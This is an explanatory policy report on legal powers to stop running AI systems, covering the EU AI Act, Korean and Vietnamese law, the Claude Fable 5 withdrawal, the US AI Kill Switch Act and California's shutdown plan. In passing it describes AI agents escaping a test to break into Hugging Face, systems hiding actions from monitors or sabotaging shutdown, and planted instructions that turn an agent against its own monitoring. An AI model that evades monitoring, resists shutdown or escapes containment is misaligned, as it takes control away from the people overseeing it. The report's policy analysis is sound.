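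| EU AI Act, article 26(5) | The organization using a high-risk system | Reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk | The organization must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authority |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, article 60 | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Whoever receives the request must activate an emergency shutdown, unless there is good cause not to |
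| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, article 12 | Developers, suppliers and state agencies | A serious incident | Companies must fix, suspend or recall the system, and agencies can require suspension or recall |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | The investment firm | An emergency | The firm can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders |

The two parts of article 14 correspond to an override and a halt. Both parts apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that pays supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

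Articles 14 and 26 were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone that date to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the agreed date is August 2, 2028.

Under the AI Act, the supplier must build a stop into the system, and the organization using the system must assign someone to oversee it. The Act doesn't specify what evidence would justify using the stop, and it gives no public authority the power to use it. National authorities can instead order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system. The European Commission can do the same for a general-purpose model, and a company that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

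These procedures are too slow for an agent. The invoice run takes an hour, but an authority can give a company up to 15 working days to fix or withdraw a system that breaks the rules, and companies can have up to 15 days to report a serious incident.

A stop under Article 26(5) can happen faster because the organization using the system doesn't have to wait for an authority. But that organization may know little about the underlying model, and it can suspend only its own use of the system.

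Korea's law gives the government direct power over running systems, but the science minister can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown. An agency could therefore request a shutdown that a company has no way to carry out. Perez also doubts that a power held by every central agency would work in an emergency, since no single body is responsible for preparing to use it. A newer Korean AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation after an investigation. It also funds research into how an emergency shutdown might work.

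Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, has the most complete division of responsibilities Perez found in any country, because both companies and the state have to be ready to act. Systems already running have 12 to 18 months to comply, but the authority can suspend one sooner, even before an incident, if it finds a risk of serious harm.

The trading rules, which have applied since January 2018, are the most specific. A firm must be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader responsible for it. Its compliance staff must also be able to reach, at any time, the people who can use the kill function. An equivalent function for the invoice agent would cancel every payment in the bank's queue.

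In the United States, no law aimed at AI lets an authority halt a running system. California does require large developers to report critical safety incidents, including a model's use of deception to subvert monitoring, and New York will do so from January 2027. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours.

Courts and regulators can order a stop under more general laws, but the process can take years. LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, which copied data from LinkedIn's pages, lasted more than five years before a permanent injunction ended the copying. It can also be hard to verify that a company has obeyed. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete algorithms it had developed using people's face data. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had done so, because an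 outsider can't easily tell whether a copy survives.

Perez considers the law weakest against small harms that accumulate and against catastrophes that move faster than a court can gather evidence. The invoice agent's errors are of the first kind, since each is worth only $2,000.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide, although it had no law designed for stopping AI. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, and Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed. The Commerce Department's order covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company cut off everyone because it couldn't apply the order selectively.

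The government cited national security and a demonstrated method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It published neither the order nor a specific finding about the danger. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

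Anthropic then trained a classifier to block the demonstrated method, and the government validated the fix. The government eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the withdrawal. Perez notes that current laws on stopping AI have almost no provisions for this kind of staged return, in which each step depends on evidence.

Anthropic clearly had the technical means to stop the models. The disagreement was over who should decide, on what evidence and with whose expertise. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't judge whether the withdrawal was justified. But an export order was clearly a poor tool for the purpose, because it was aimed at foreigners and also cut off every American user.

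That same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, despite objecting. The request was based on a voluntary agreement, so the government again did not rely on a legal power to stop AI.

### Bills in Congress

On July 23, 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to create such a power. Lieu described it as "urgent, common sense legislation", according to Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also known as H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI companies to be able to take four measures:

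1. Stop inference, which means running the model to produce output.
2. End users' access to the system.
3. Suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use.
4. Shut the system down.

The bill would cover companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the system would also have to be worth more than $100 million.

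The secretary of homeland security could order any of the four measures after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
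- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The secretary would then check this by audit or inspection. A company that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

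The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as rejected. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

The bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), lawmakers cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill, yet OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped. But the bill has no such definition for "other structured testing", so it might not cover the incident lawmakers cited.

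The bill wouldn't help in the invoice case either. The company doesn't offer the agent to others, and its $300,000 loss is far below the threshold. The agent was also pursuing the intended goal, but with the wrong account numbers.

Perez identifies further gaps. The secretary has to wait until an incident has occurred, even if serious harm is imminent. An order has no time limit, and the bill sets no conditions for bringing the system back. The bill also doesn't specify the sequence in which a company should apply the measures, or cover the chips and power supply the model runs on.

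H.R. 9917 went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and had not become law by late November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the shutdown powers in its lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the next Congress in January. If the bill hasn't passed by then, someone will have to reintroduce it.

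Other legislators besides Lieu have also proposed bills. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an overview from a research center at Georgetown University, lists Senate bill 5417 and a bill from Representative Thomas Kean among recent attempts to require kill switches. Both were still proposals when the overview appeared on November 12.

### California's plan for a shutdown power

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut down a model, its training and any versions of it under their control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

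On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of the bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order convened experts to recommend changes to state law and explore how companies and the state could ensure that someone could shut down a dangerous model. It did not itself create a power to shut down AI.

The state released the resulting recommendations on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists independent testing throughout a model's development and use, verified shutdown procedures at each company, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state could use this authority when a company refuses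 to contain a system. Companies would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

The plan needs legislation, and lawmakers can introduce new bills from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### The case for a public power to stop AI

A company that sells access to a model usually knows the most about what the model can do, and it may design the tests and interpret the results. But it loses money when it shuts the model down, which gives it a strong reason not to order a stop. If no public authority has the power to order one, the decision is left to the company.

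Companies may also fail to cooperate when a stop requires several of them to act. The Conficker worm began spreading worldwide in 2008, and antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Stopping an agent could likewise require action from a model provider, a cloud company and a bank. A government with the right powers could compel all of them to act.

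Requiring companies to build a shutdown capability is easier to justify than letting officials order its use. A supporter quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office points out that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. A law requiring them to build and test a shutdown capability would address this, even if only the company could activate it. Such a law would not help if a company refused to shut its model down, which is the situation California's proposal is meant to cover.

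### When a stop does more harm than good

Officials will sometimes have to act on weak evidence, so some stops will be mistakes. Suppose a one-day shutdown of a popular model would cost its users $20 million, and the model might otherwise cause $1 billion in damage. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is 5%, because it prevents an expected loss of $50 million, but not if the chance is 1%, because the expected loss is then only $10 million.

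Suspending only the accounts involved would be worthwhile even at 1% if it prevented the same damage at a cost of $100,000. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that would end the incident, find out who controls that measure, and plan how to check that it has worked. Suspending an account may be enough to stop a criminal using a commercial model, but an escaped agent may require several broader measures at once.

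A broad stop mostly harms people who have done nothing wrong. If the government shut down the invoice agent's model after payment 60 because of an incident at another company, the remaining 180 suppliers would have to wait for $360,000. A hospital or power company could face much worse. H.R. 9917 would require the secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and measures such as moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

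The invoice company could prepare by setting up its harness to switch to another model, as long as the switch doesn't undo a halt aimed at the invoice agent itself.

### Political misuse

An official could also use a stop to punish a company or favor its competitors. Under H.R. 9917, the secretary would decide both whether an incident had occurred and what to do about it. Hiding an action from a monitor would count as an incident even if it caused no harm. A model with hundreds of millions of users might well do this somewhere, which would give a hostile official a legal pretext to act against almost any large AI company.

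The bill requires the response to be proportionate and lets a court review it. But an order would stay in force while the company appealed to the secretary, and a shutdown as short as Fable 5's 19 days could end before a court ruled. By then, customers might have moved to a competitor.

Perez proposes tighter limits on emergency orders. Each order would identify the activity to stop, give reasons and limit disruption to other users. It would expire after a short period unless the government showed again that the order was necessary. It would also specify what had to happen before the system could return and who could certify that it had happened. The companies affected could get a prompt review.

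In the Fable 5 case, these rules would have required the government to give its reasons and set an end date. Publishing the details of a safeguard's weakness could help attackers, but a court could examine them in private.

### Attacks that use the stop itself

A control that can shut down a model for millions of people is a tempting target for attackers. An attacker who forged a government order, or took over the system a company uses to carry one out, could disable emergency services that depend on the model. Perez therefore recommends verifying who issued an order and whether that person has the authority to require that measure. For example, an official authorized to suspend one account should not be able to shut down the whole model.

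For a broad shutdown, a company could also call the agency back on a known number and require two employees to approve it. This would take several minutes, so the company could immediately suspend the accounts named in the order while it checked the rest.

These checks wouldn't stop an attacker who provoked a genuine order. A competitor might plant instructions that caused a rival's agent to interfere with its own monitoring, then report the result as an incident. The order and the incident would both be real, but the agent would have misbehaved only because of the planted instructions. To discover this, investigators would need the agent's inputs as well as its actions, and H.R. 9917 does not explicitly require companies to preserve those inputs.
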